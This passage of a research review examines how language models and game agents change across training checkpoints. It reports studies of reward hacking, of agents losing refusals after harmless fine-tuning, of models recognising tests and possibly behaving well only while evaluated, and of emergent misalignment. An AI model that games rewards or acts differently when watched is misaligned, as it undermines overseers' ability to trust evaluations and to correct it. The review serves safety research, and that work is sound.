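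It may also be more useful to predict when a model's underlying rate of hacking begins to climb than when its first hack appears, because the timing of the first hack can be mostly luck. For example, a model that hacks once in every 1,000 attempts before training has a 23% chance of producing at least one hack in a step of 256 attempts. On average, its first hack will appear within five steps even if its weights never change. Researchers could estimate the underlying rate by drawing many thousands of attempts from each saved checkpoint.

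Researchers could then probe the same checkpoints at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, to see whether the probe's reading starts to rise before the hacking rate does. Even if it clearly does, they would need to compare the probe's predictions with a forecast based on behaviour. Deng and colleagues recorded the attempts, rewards and detected hacks at every step of 325 training runs, but no activations. Adding a probe's reading to a simulator like theirs would test whether it improves the forecast.

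## Recognition of harm and of testing during post-training

Further training can teach a model to exploit its reward, and it can also change what the model recognises. For safety, it especially matters whether the model recognises that a request or an action is harmful, and whether it recognises that someone is testing it. A model that recognises harm can refuse to help. If it recognises a test, it can behave well until the test ends and then stop.

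A model's recognition of harm and of testing may both change during post-training, which is everything developers do to a language model after pretraining it on general text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns from scores on its own answers. Most of the reward hacking studies used reinforcement learning, but almost all the results below come from supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about how recognition changes when a model learns from the consequences of its own actions.

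### Harmful words and harmful actions

An agent can do harm without writing anything alarming. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, give the example of an agent that pays an invoice when the user only authorised a review. The vendor and amount are correct, so the payment looks harmless unless one compares it with the instructions. They call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which is explicit in a request or an action.

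To study each kind of harm separately, the researchers built matched pairs of trajectories, which are records of an agent's instructions, actions and results. In the tool-use pairs, the messages and the final action are identical, but the unsafe version leaves out part of the description of the tool the agent calls. In the content pairs, the scenario and tools are the same, but only one trajectory contains harmful content.

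Jiao and Anderson gave these pairs to three guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. The guards' outputs ranked the unsafe trajectory higher in more than 70% of the content pairs, but did no better than chance on the tool-use pairs. The researchers then calculated a direction from the average difference in activations between unsafe and safe trajectories, and tested it on pairs they had left out. On the tool-use pairs, this direction ranked the unsafe trajectory higher in up to 94% of cases for the guards and up to 98% for the general-purpose models they were built on. When the researchers instead shortened the description of a tool the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance.

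Safety fine-tuning evidently didn't create this information, since it was at least as readable in the models from which the guards were fine-tuned. Nor did it train the guards to use the information when assigning labels. But this comparison covers only the start and end of the guards' fine-tuning, so it can't show when the general-purpose models acquired the information.

The directions for the two harms were nearly perpendicular in most layers. Noise in the estimates doesn't explain this, because directions calculated from separate halves of the pairs for the same harm had cosine similarities of up to 0.81 in one model and 0.87 in another. A probe for harmful content may therefore miss unsafe tool use.

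The meaning of the tool-use direction is less certain. It may encode that a call doesn't match the tool's description, without encoding that the mismatch is dangerous. The models also processed only recorded trajectories, and a network might recognise a bad payment in a recorded trajectory but not when choosing its own next action.

Jiao and Anderson trained a linear probe on examples from six collections of labelled trajectories. Its macro F1 averaged 80.7%, compared with 62.3% for the best guard. When they left each collection out of training in turn and tested on it, the probe's average fell to 62.6%, and the guard's was 61.1%. Much of the probe's advantage therefore depended on having seen similar examples.

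### Agents that complete more harmful tasks

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when none of the examples is harmful. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train language models on only harmless demonstrations of navigating websites or writing code. They then gave the agents harmful tasks. The table shows the rates before and after fine-tuning.

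| Model | Web tasks completed | Web tasks refused | Code tasks completed | Code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |

After fine-tuning, all three models completed more of the harmful tasks, but only Llama refused harmful web tasks less often. The other two had rarely refused them before. In a separate test before fine-tuning, the models completed only 2–5% of the harmless web tasks, so some of the rise in harmful completions probably reflects greater competence.

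To test whether the agents still recognized harm, Hahm and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate harmful from harmless chat requests. On harmful web tasks, the probe's average score across the text indicated harm, even though the agents failed to refuse. The score was high at phrases such as "hacking tools" but low at the last token before the agent's response.

Adding the probe's direction to the activations at that last position raised the Llama agent's refusal rate on harmful web tasks from 0% to 95.9%. (The unsteered agent's refusal rate was 8% in the table but 0% in this experiment.) The researchers also searched for short texts that would make the agent refuse. A text placed at the start of the agent's response brought the refusal rate to 79.4% and raised the last-token reading. The best text they found for the end of the user's request brought the refusal rate to only 14.3%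 and left the reading low.

These results suggest that the agents carry information about harm but don't use it at the point where they decide how to respond. It's less clear that fine-tuning caused this. The main comparison of probe readings is between agents with and without the added text, not between models before and after fine-tuning, so the last-token reading may have been low from the start. The steering also made agents refuse harmless tasks, so it may trigger refusal directly instead of strengthening their recognition of harm.

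A probe that responds to "hacking tools" may also be detecting only alarming words. If so, it would probably be little help in detecting the unauthorised invoice payment, which involves none.

### Similar refusals after different training

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ internally because of how they learned to refuse. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DANGERLENS*, tested this by applying supervised fine-tuning to Qwen1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests. They trained another copy first on 1,000 responses that complied with such requests, then gave it the same safety training. Both copies almost never complied with the harmful requests in a standard test.

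The researchers then trained both copies on the same new set of harmful examples. At all three sizes, the copy with the earlier harmful training relapsed faster at first. That earlier training still affected how the copy responded to further training, even though the refusal rates had not shown this.

To look for a difference before the relapse, Yang and colleagues translated activations from intermediate layers into words. Their method estimates how activations at one layer affect the final layer, then uses the model's output step to rank every word in its vocabulary. They kept the 20 highest-ranked words at four points in each response. They then had a language model judge whether each word named a concrete harmful goal or a means of achieving one, without telling it which copy the word came from.

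At every model size, the copies with harmful training had more dangerous words in their lists on average. The 4-billion-weight model had the largest average difference, 0.106 words per list of 20, or about one extra dangerous word in every nine lists. The difference peaked at 0.255 near the middle of that network.

The size of the difference depended on the translation method. In a check on one training run per model size, a simpler method gave differences of −0.006, 0.052 and 0.035, from smallest to largest model. Yang and colleagues' method gave 0.111, 0.121 and 0.100.

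The words are also hard to interpret. In one example, the model refused a request while "phishing" was among its top candidates. After 200 new harmful examples, it used the word in an unsafe answer. But a model also needs to represent phishing to recognise such a request and refuse it. The judge assigned each word's role from the request and the word alone, so it couldn't tell whether the network was using the word to recognise the request or to answer it.

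The researchers read the activations while each copy wrote its own response, so one copy's count could also be higher because its refusals name the danger more often. Giving both copies the same refusal text would remove this difference.

Yang and colleagues examined the model's internals only at the end of safety training. Measurements at earlier checkpoints could show whether the difference is a remnant of the harmful phase that gradually shrinks during safety training, or whether it shrinks at first and then stays the same.

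### Learning to recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. Researchers measure it by using probes inside the network and by counting remarks such as "this looks like a test" in the model's text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau used both methods at several stages of post-training.

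They used the open Olmo3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. For each size they compared the pretrained model (Base), the versions after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO), and a final version that reasons in writing (Think). Their main text describes Think only as a reasoning-oriented variant, which isn't enough to attribute its results to reinforcement learning.

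At each stage, they calculated a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt indicated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was being evaluated. They then tested whether this direction separated real chats from questions in MASK, a test of honesty. It already did so to some extent in the Base models. The AUC rose after supervised fine-tuning and changed little in later stages.

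The direction itself followed the same pattern. The cosine similarity between the direction in Base and in the later stages was about 0.72 in the smaller model (an angle of about 44 degrees) and 0.83 in the larger one (about 34 degrees). Among SFT, DPO and Think, the similarity was at least 0.998 (less than 4 degrees).

This supports Heidari and colleagues' conclusion that supervised fine-tuning played the central part, but the change may not be specific to testing. Supervised fine-tuning also teaches a model the format of a conversation, and the probe reads the last token of a formatted prompt. Many directions unrelated to testing might also change during fine-tuning and then remain stable, as all of Wu and Tang's directions remained stable during reinforcement learning. Comparing the testing direction with some of these unrelated directions would show whether it develops differently from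 them.

In several layers of the Olmo models, the direction's AUC fell below 0.5, meaning that MASK questions tended to score as more like real use than the real chats did. The strongest results come from the best layer in each model, and a direction that reverses its ranking in other layers may be picking up topic or style.

The models' answers provide even weaker evidence. For each version, a language model judge rated 3,000 answers to MASK questions. This table gives the share of answers with any sign of evaluation awareness and the share the judge rated as explicitly aware (calculated here from the published scores).

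| Stage | 7B, any sign | 7B, explicit | 32B, any sign | 32B, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.50% | 0.33% | 0.90% | 0.53% |
| SFT | 3.73% | 0.17% | 3.37% | 0.07% |
| DPO | 2.50% | 0.23% | 3.83% | 0.13% |
| Think | 3.23% | 0.20% | 6.10% | 0.13% |

The first measure rose after supervised fine-tuning, and in the larger model it rose again at the Think stage. But all of the increase came from answers that the judge rated "weak or ambiguous", and models that reason in writing have more chances to make ambiguous remarks. Explicit awareness was most common in the Base models, although the differences are uncertain because each version gave at most 16 such answers.

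The probe's reading for a question hardly predicted whether the model would remark on being tested, but steering the activations towards the testing side made such remarks more common. This effect grew over the training stages in the smaller Olmo model but was strongest at Base in the larger one, although the abstract reports growth in both. The steering results therefore don't show that post-training steadily strengthens the link between the representation and what the model says.

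### Tests or test formats

A larger comparison also links test recognition to post-training, but suggests that much of what models learn is what benchmarks look like. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify conversations as tests or real use. Within a model family, instruction-tuned versions had AUCs 0.05–0.17 higher than pretrained versions. Developers often combine several kinds of training to make instruction-tuned models, so this gain can't be attributed to supervised fine-tuning alone. Switching on written reasoning made no reliable difference, but that changes how a model is used, not how it was trained.

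Nayan and colleagues then used prompts that cross format with purpose, so that some real requests look like benchmark questions and some tests look like casual chat. The AUC of one instruction-trained model, Gemma2-9B, fell from 0.676 to 0.508, apparently because the earlier score had depended on format. Heidari and colleagues' comparison of MASK with real chats could also reflect format rather than purpose, although they used matched pairs to find the direction, which reduces this risk.

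Still, there is evidence of an internal signal that doesn't depend entirely on wording. On another set of questions, rewriting the prompts reduced Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better in it. Llama-3.1-8B complied with more harmful requests when Nayan and colleagues steered it towards "test", and with fewer when they steered it towards "real use". The shifts were about 7.5 percentage points, and steering with random vectors didn't produce them.

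### Spoken awareness under reinforcement learning

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a much larger increase in spoken awareness, from 2% to 20.6% over a reinforcement learning run. In the larger Olmo model, the broadest measure of spoken awareness rose from 0.9% to 6.1% over all of post-training.

The two results are compatible, since they involve different models and tests. The Olmo study has only one checkpoint per stage, so it can't show how awareness changes within a stage. But because the results differ, it is risky to conclude from Olmo that recognition of tests stops changing after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning could leave the internal direction in place and still make a model much more likely to write that it is being tested.

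A count of remarks can't distinguish better recognition from a greater tendency to comment. Researchers could separate the two by refitting a probe at every checkpoint on activations from the end of the prompt, as with reward hacking. If the probe's accuracy stayed flat while remarks became ten times as common, training would mainly have changed what the model says.

Developers are best placed to do this because they hold the intermediate snapshots of their own models. They also have a practical reason to do it. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) in which Anthropic says an outside evaluator refused to give a verdict on a model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had mentioned being tested so often.

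### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Timing is also central to a dispute about emergent misalignment, which occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When they asked it unrelated questions, it expressed a willingness to harm people. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) both examined checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning to see how emergent misalignment develops.

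| | Rao and colleagues | Schreiber and Goldstein |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights |
| Training data | Mainly risky financial advice | Insecure code, then reckless medical advice |
| Checkpoints | Every 5 steps, with about 700 steps per phase | Every 5 steps of about 40, for the open models |
| Test of misalignment | Share of coherent answers that a judge scores below 30 out of 100 | Significant gap in average score between models trained on insecure and secure code |
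| Internal measure | Direction of change in the trained weights | None |

Rao and colleagues set out to check a result by Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), who, by their account, had found a sharp internal transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour. The method makes the trained part of the network as small as possible. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and adds a product of two trained vectors, $a$ and $b$, multiplied by a constant $s$:

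$$W' = W + s\,ba^\top$$

Researchers can then follow how each vector moves during training. If $v_t$ is one of the vectors at step $t$, the measure is

$$c_t=\cos(v_{t+5}-v_t,\;v_{t-5}-v_t)$$

If the vector keeps moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and $c_t$ is −1. It is 0 for a right-angle turn and 1 if the vector reverses. A spike in $c_t$ marks a sudden change in the direction of training. Like the LLC, $c_t$ describes the weights, not the activations.

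Rao and colleagues trained the model first on risky advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They found a spike at about step 200 of the first phase but no similar spike in the later phases. In those phases, the measure oscillated regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. They also found no link between the spike and the rate of misaligned answers.

This is good evidence against using the spike as a general warning sign. It is weaker evidence against an abrupt change the first time a model becomes misaligned, because the first phase most closely matches the original experiment and did contain a spike. The comparison with behaviour is also uncertain, because the spike comes from training a single pair of vectors, while the misalignment rates the paper cites alongside it are labelled as coming from a larger set-up that trained many more weights.

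The researchers also found that the data can easily distort the timing of behaviour. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to cure the model of misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, risky advice could misalign the model again.

### Whether misalignment comes after the task

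Schreiber and Goldstein asked when misalignment appears relative to the skill the model is supposed to learn. They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, so that general damage from fine-tuning wouldn't count as emergent misalignment. Only 2 of the 12 open models became misaligned with both random seeds, and those two each had more than 200 billion weights.

Three other models became misaligned with one seed, bringing the total to seven affected training runs. For each run, the researchers found the last checkpoint without a significant gap in alignment. By that point, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task. The researchers conclude that misalignment comes from training beyond what the task needs, and that stopping early can prevent it.

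The runs vary considerably around the average. In Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 96.6% of the task, and at step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75.1%. The steps listed for the seven runs are all multiples of four, although the paper gives the checkpoint interval as five. With either interval, each onset is uncertain by about a tenth of the training run.

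The definition also tends to date the onset too late. A checkpoint counts as safe if the gap in alignment isn't statistically significant, so a small gap may exist well before the test can detect it. More answers per checkpoint could move the measured onset earlier in the same models.

The point at which broader misbehaviour appears to begin depends even more on which behaviour is tested. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base showed no significant misalignment on the main test until after step 36, when it had learned 98.5% of the task. In the same run, its accuracy on a test of truthfulness had fallen significantly by step 3, when it had learned only 5.9%.

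The training data can also reverse the conclusion. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest this is because medical advice is closer in meaning than code is to their test questions about harm and safety. If so, the risky financial advice in Rao and colleagues' experiment might also have caused misalignment early, rather than late as Schreiber and Goldstein found with code.

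These findings don't establish whether a representation changes abruptly. A turn in the weights could come before, during or after a gradual change in the activations, and misaligned answers could remain rare until that change passes some threshold. Rao and colleagues mention that Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal features for misaligned personas, one of which strongly predicted emergent misalignment. Researchers could track such features at every checkpoint in models trained on insecure and secure code, with several seeds and answers of similar length. If the features grew only in the insecure-code models, and before the gap in alignment became detectable, researchers could measure the lead time, which neither study could do.

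## What a series of checkpoints shows that one trained network cannot

Tracking an internal feature across checkpoints shows when it grows. To learn how the network computes the feature and how later layers use it, researchers usually have to analyze a single network in detail, which is so slow that they rarely do it at more than one point in training. Researchers can compare the two approaches in Sokoban, because one group has traced an agent's planning to particular weights and then followed some of those weights back through training.

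### How the finished network builds a path

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the group started by probing a trained DRC agent. The probe predicted the boxes' moves up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. The researchers found no sign that the network held competing plans at the same time. They concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't choose between plans by comparing their values.

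In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then inspected all 96 channels of the same network. Each channel is a map of activations laid out like the board. In 59 of them, the activations trace the planned path of the agent or a box. For example, a high activation in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Researchers can therefore read the plan directly, without training a probe.

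Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover 10 to 50 moves ahead. This lets the network plan two pushes across the same square. If one box has to cross it rightwards first and another has to cross it downwards later, a long-term channel stores the second push until the agent has made the first.

The network constructs paths with kernels, small grids of weights that determine how each square's activation depends on its neighbours. One set of kernels starts short path segments next to boxes and targets. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these segments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Leaving out turns and much other detail, an idealised update for the "right" channel along a row of squares would be

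$$r_x \leftarrow r_x + a\,r_{x-1} + b\,r_{x+1} - c\,d_x - w_x$$

Here $r_x$ is the channel's activation at square $x$, $d_x$ is the "down" channel's activation there, $w_x$ is positive at walls and zero elsewhere, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are positive constants. The $a$ term extends a path to the right from a box, and the $b$ term extends one backwards from a target. The "down" channel has a matching $c$ term, so the stronger direction suppresses the weaker one. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.

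The same update produces backtracking. If square 4 is a wall, $w_4$ makes $r_4$ negative. The $b$ term then lowers $r_3$, and the next update lowers $r_2$ too. The path gets shorter, starting from the end at the wall, and another path can take its place.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network:

| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase the memory of all 59 path channels at every step | Solve rate falls by 57.6% |
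| Erase the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels | Solve rate falls by 41.3% |
| Erase the memory of the 37 other channels | Solve rate falls by 10.5% |
| Remove the kernels that connect "down" and "right" | Two equally good paths both stay active |
| Make the negative activations at walls positive | The planned path runs through the wall |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they involve the same number of channels. The last two rows describe single levels that the researchers designed. They also tested the backtracking mechanism on 512 levels. Changing the negative activations stopped the neighbouring part of the path from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The researchers expected a lower figure for short-term channels because negative activations there also help to select between directions.

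Editing the path channels also changed the agent's moves. Edits to the channels that hold the agent's own path worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. For the boxes' paths, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, too close to distinguish the two methods. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which would explain how an accurate probe can steer the agent poorly.

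### What the circuit explains

Bush and colleagues' corridor experiments did not show whether their agent was searching or whether information just needed time to cross the board. In this network the two explanations are largely the same, because the search consists of activations spreading from square to square.

The circuit also explains why the agent, which loses 0.1 points per step in this version of the game, usually takes the shorter of two routes. The network evidently favours a path that connects early, which in ordinary play is usually the shorter one, rather than comparing the lengths of the paths. When Taufeeque and colleagues started it with a path of 13 squares and a path of 7, each two squares short of completion, it chose the longer one. It chose the shorter one when the longer path was three squares short.

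Knowing the mechanism made it possible to repair a failure. On boards much larger than those in training, activations fade before a long path is complete. Making the kernels that maintain the network's memory 20% stronger let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, where it had previously failed above 15 by 15. An onset curve would not have revealed this problem, because a probe could produce the same curve for a network that counted steps or one whose activations never faded.

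Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. They have strong evidence that it constructs, prunes and selects paths, but it is less clear what it would mean for the network to have a goal beyond completing a path. They also could not label 21 channels, and they can't explain when the agent switches from one box to another or why moving the agent one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, sometimes changes its plan.

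### What only earlier checkpoints can show

In the finished network, the kernels that start, extend and select paths exist together. Removing one set shows whether the network needs it now, but not which set formed first. One might expect extension to form first, since there is nothing to select until there are paths. Taufeeque and colleagues state that extension and selection emerged in distinct phases, but their published measurements track only the winner-takes-all kernels, which select paths.

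For each checkpoint, they averaged the weights that connect each direction's channels to themselves, $s$, and to the channels for other directions, $c$. They then calculated

$$\frac{s-c}{|s|+|c|}$$

This value was about −1 early in training and reached +1 at 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through the 2 billion training steps. The researchers describe the change as a rapid phase transition.

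Much of the abruptness comes from the formula. If $s$ is positive and $c$ is negative, the fraction's numerator and denominator are equal, so the result is 1 however small the weights are. The first three rows of this table use invented values, and the last uses the approximate final values from the paper.

| Stage | $s$ | $c$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −0.002 | 0.001 | −1 |
| A little later | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
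| Later still | 0.002 | −0.001 | 1 |
| End of training | 0.5 | −0.2 | 1 |

The published measure therefore shows when a sign changed. The weights continued to grow long afterwards, so the mechanism may have become strong enough to affect the agent's play much later than 19 million steps. Removing the kernels at several checkpoints would show when they began to affect play. The researchers also chose the channels by their roles in the finished network, and some may have had different roles early in training.

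Earlier checkpoints can also reveal structures that later disappear or change function. Barez and colleagues describe small transformers that learned to use examples in their input and then, while their training loss was still falling, lost this ability and relied on memorised answers instead. In other language models, attention heads that continued repeated sequences turned into heads that infer a task from examples. A researcher who studied only the final model could identify the second function correctly and still be wrong about why the heads first formed.

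A training record can also explain differences between networks that behave alike. Yang and colleagues' safety-trained copies behaved alike until new harmful examples made one relapse faster. Examining the finished copies might reveal an internal difference, but not which part of their training caused it. Elliott and colleagues found that, within a single run, the LLC kept falling after the mouse's behaviour had settled, so a network can keep changing internally even when its policy is stable.

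### When a series misleads

Wide spacing between checkpoints can make gradual growth look sudden. If Taufeeque and colleagues had saved only the checkpoints at 10 and 20 million steps, any path from the first value to the second would have fitted their data. Saving more checkpoints solves this only if the measure can itself change gradually.

A plan might count as correct only if all ten of its moves are correct. If errors are independent, the share of correct plans rises from 3% to 11%, 35% and 60% as the accuracy for each move rises from 70% to 80%, 90% and 95%. The ability to plan seems to appear suddenly, although the network improves steadily. Plotting the accuracy for single moves as well would show the steady improvement. A sharp change in behaviour can also be the sum of many small ones. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually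 and their combined effect produced an abrupt improvement.

Two curves that rise together may have a common cause. In Sokoban, for example, growing general competence might raise both. More checkpoints only trace the same curves more precisely, so they can't show whether one structure depends on the other. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the formation of one structure and see whether the other changes.

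Barez and colleagues give two examples from language models. In the first, Catherine Olsson and colleagues (2022) studied induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. These normally require two layers, because one head has to pass information to another. The researchers built the first head's contribution into the architecture. One-layer models then learned to benefit from long contexts, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. In the second, researchers suppressed attention to grammatical structure during training, which delayed the grammatical ability that normally develops after this attention. Both experiments give much better evidence of causation than matching training curves.

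### Training again from a saved checkpoint

Changes in the states an agent visits are harder to control for. Testing every frozen checkpoint on the same states removes the effect of these changes on a probe's score, but the states the agent visited during training also affected what it learned. To separate the influences on learning, researchers can make two copies of a checkpoint, change one condition for one copy, and continue training both. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment.

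Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play Atari video games. The agents estimated the value of each action and usually took the one with the highest estimate. Partway through a run of 200 million steps, the researchers made two copies of an agent. They froze one, which continued to play, and trained the other only on the frozen copy's play. In all but the easiest games, the trained copy quickly became much worse, even though it had started with the same weights and the frozen copy already played well.

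Ostrovski and colleagues attribute this to actions that the frozen copy rarely took, because its games contained little information to correct the other copy's estimates for those actions. If training happened to push one estimate too high, the other copy would start taking that action but would never learn from the consequences. The collapse also occurred when the researchers trained the network directly on the returns in the recorded games, so it didn't depend on the network learning from its own estimates.

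In a related experiment, two agents started with different random weights, and one learned from the other's games. The learner performed worse, but the gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of its data came from its own play, and disappeared at 50%. The gap also disappeared when the learner shared the other agent's lower layers and trained only its own output layer. Retraining the layers that form the representation therefore seems to contribute to the gap.

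Given these results, training two branches on the same recorded games to control for changing states may destroy the skill the researchers want to study. It may be better to change one feature of the environment, such as the number of predators, and let each branch collect its own data. Researchers could then freeze both branches and probe them on the same states. But Ostrovski and colleagues measured scores and value estimates, not representations of plans or danger. The Sokoban agent also learned with a different algorithm, so its performance might not collapse in the same way.

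Branching can also show when an outcome becomes settled. Barez and colleagues describe experiments on other networks in which researchers restarted training from the same checkpoint with different random noise. Copies that branched early could end up with distinct solutions, while later branches tended to end up with closely related ones. To compare two copies with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$, the researchers measured the loss along the straight line between them,

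$$w(t)=(1-t)\,w_A+t\,w_B, \qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

If the loss rises between the two copies, they may work differently, though a flat loss doesn't rule that out. In the cheese grid, branches from successive checkpoints could show when in training a mouse becomes bound to go through the corner-seeking stage.

Deng and colleagues also trained several branches of one language model, but only from the start of reinforcement learning. They recorded only behaviour, so their runs don't show when the branches began to differ internally.

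### The case for studying development

Developmental interpretability, a research programme set out by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues in 2023, seeks to explain training itself. According to Barez and colleagues, its central claim is that many properties that are hard to analyse in a fixed network are easier to understand by studying how they formed. Its proponents look for measurable signs of that process, such as the LLC, which can distinguish two models with the same loss. Elliott and colleagues extended the programme's theory from supervised learning to reinforcement learning.

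Naomi Saphra argued in the same year that researchers who study only the final checkpoint may misjudge the function or origin of what they find. The changed attention heads support her point about origins. The Sokoban circuit suggests a limit to her point about function, since Taufeeque and colleagues learned a good deal about what the kernels do without knowing when they formed.

For safety, the main reason to study a series of checkpoints is that they might provide early warning. The best-known evidence comes from small networks trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. These networks soon fit their training examples, but remain near chance on new ones for a long time before improving sharply. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that the circuit responsible for the improvement had been growing gradually during the plateau.

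To measure that growth, however, they first had to reverse-engineer the finished network. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise needed the finished Sokoban circuit to know which kernels to follow. Developmental studies of this kind depend on snapshot studies, and they can't warn researchers during the first run in which a mechanism appears. Researchers can instead estimate a version of the LLC for each attention head without specifying the head's function beforehand. This method helped them find a previously unknown circuit, but only in a two-layer model.

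Barez and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective, but they cite two steps towards prediction. In one study, internal features sometimes revealed emergent misalignment before behavioural tests did. In another, researchers predicted later reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82. The second study used measures such as the diversity of the model's answers and how far its policy had drifted, so it supports monitoring training more than monitoring representations.

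### Storage, computation and access

Checkpoints of small agents take up little storage. The Sokoban network has 1.29 million weights, which take up about 5 megabytes at four bytes each, so saving it after every million steps of a 2-billion-step run would require about 10 gigabytes. A language model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so 200 checkpoints would require 2.8 terabytes. To resume training exactly as before, researchers also need to save the optimiser's state, which can be several times larger than the weights, and, for some algorithms, a store of recent experience.

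The compute needed to analyze each checkpoint depends on the method. Refitting a small probe takes little, but on the cheese grid, a single estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC) took longer than training the agent. Fully explaining a circuit also takes a lot of human work at each checkpoint. Outside researchers depend on the checkpoints that developers release. The public Pythia checkpoints, for instance, cover pretraining, so they can't show what reinforcement learning changes.

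### A study that combines both

A combined study of Sokoban could begin with at least five training runs, with checkpoints every million steps up to 70 million. In Taufeeque and colleagues' agent, most of the gain from thinking had developed by that point. Researchers would set thresholds in advance for readable plans and for the gain from thinking, then record when each run reaches them. They would also record both the size and the sign of the extension and winner-takes-all kernels.

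Next, researchers would reverse-engineer one checkpoint from shortly before plans become readable and one from shortly after. Taufeeque and colleagues' automatic labelling method could speed this up. It labels a channel if the channel's activations predict a move with an AUC above 0.95, and they used it to find similar path channels in four more networks trained from different seeds. Its F1 score for box and agent channels was 73.7%, so researchers would still need to check the labels. Labelling the channels afresh at each checkpoint would avoid assuming that they always had their final roles.

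The researchers would then steer both checkpoints by editing the path channels, using random edits of equal size as a control. If steering worked only at the later checkpoint, they could compare the two circuits to see which connection was missing from the earlier one.

A branching experiment could test whether that connection helped produce the gain. From the earlier checkpoint, one copy would train normally, a second would train with the winner-takes-all kernels held at zero, and a third would train with an equal number of other kernels held at zero. If the gain from thinking came late only in the second copy, the formation of the winner-takes-all kernels probably contributed to it. If the gain came on time in all three, the agent didn't need those kernels to develop it. Running three copies of five agents for 50 million steps each would take 750 million steps, less than half the original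 run.

Researchers can't yet reverse-engineer a whole language model in this detail, so they would have to study a narrower mechanism, such as the one that computes a direction for shortcuts. They could use a probe at the end of the prompt to track when this direction emerges across checkpoints. They could then start two training runs from a checkpoint saved before hacking begins to spread, one with the shortcut direction removed and the other with a random direction removed. If hacking were delayed only in the first run, that would be evidence that the model uses the shortcut direction when it learns to hack.
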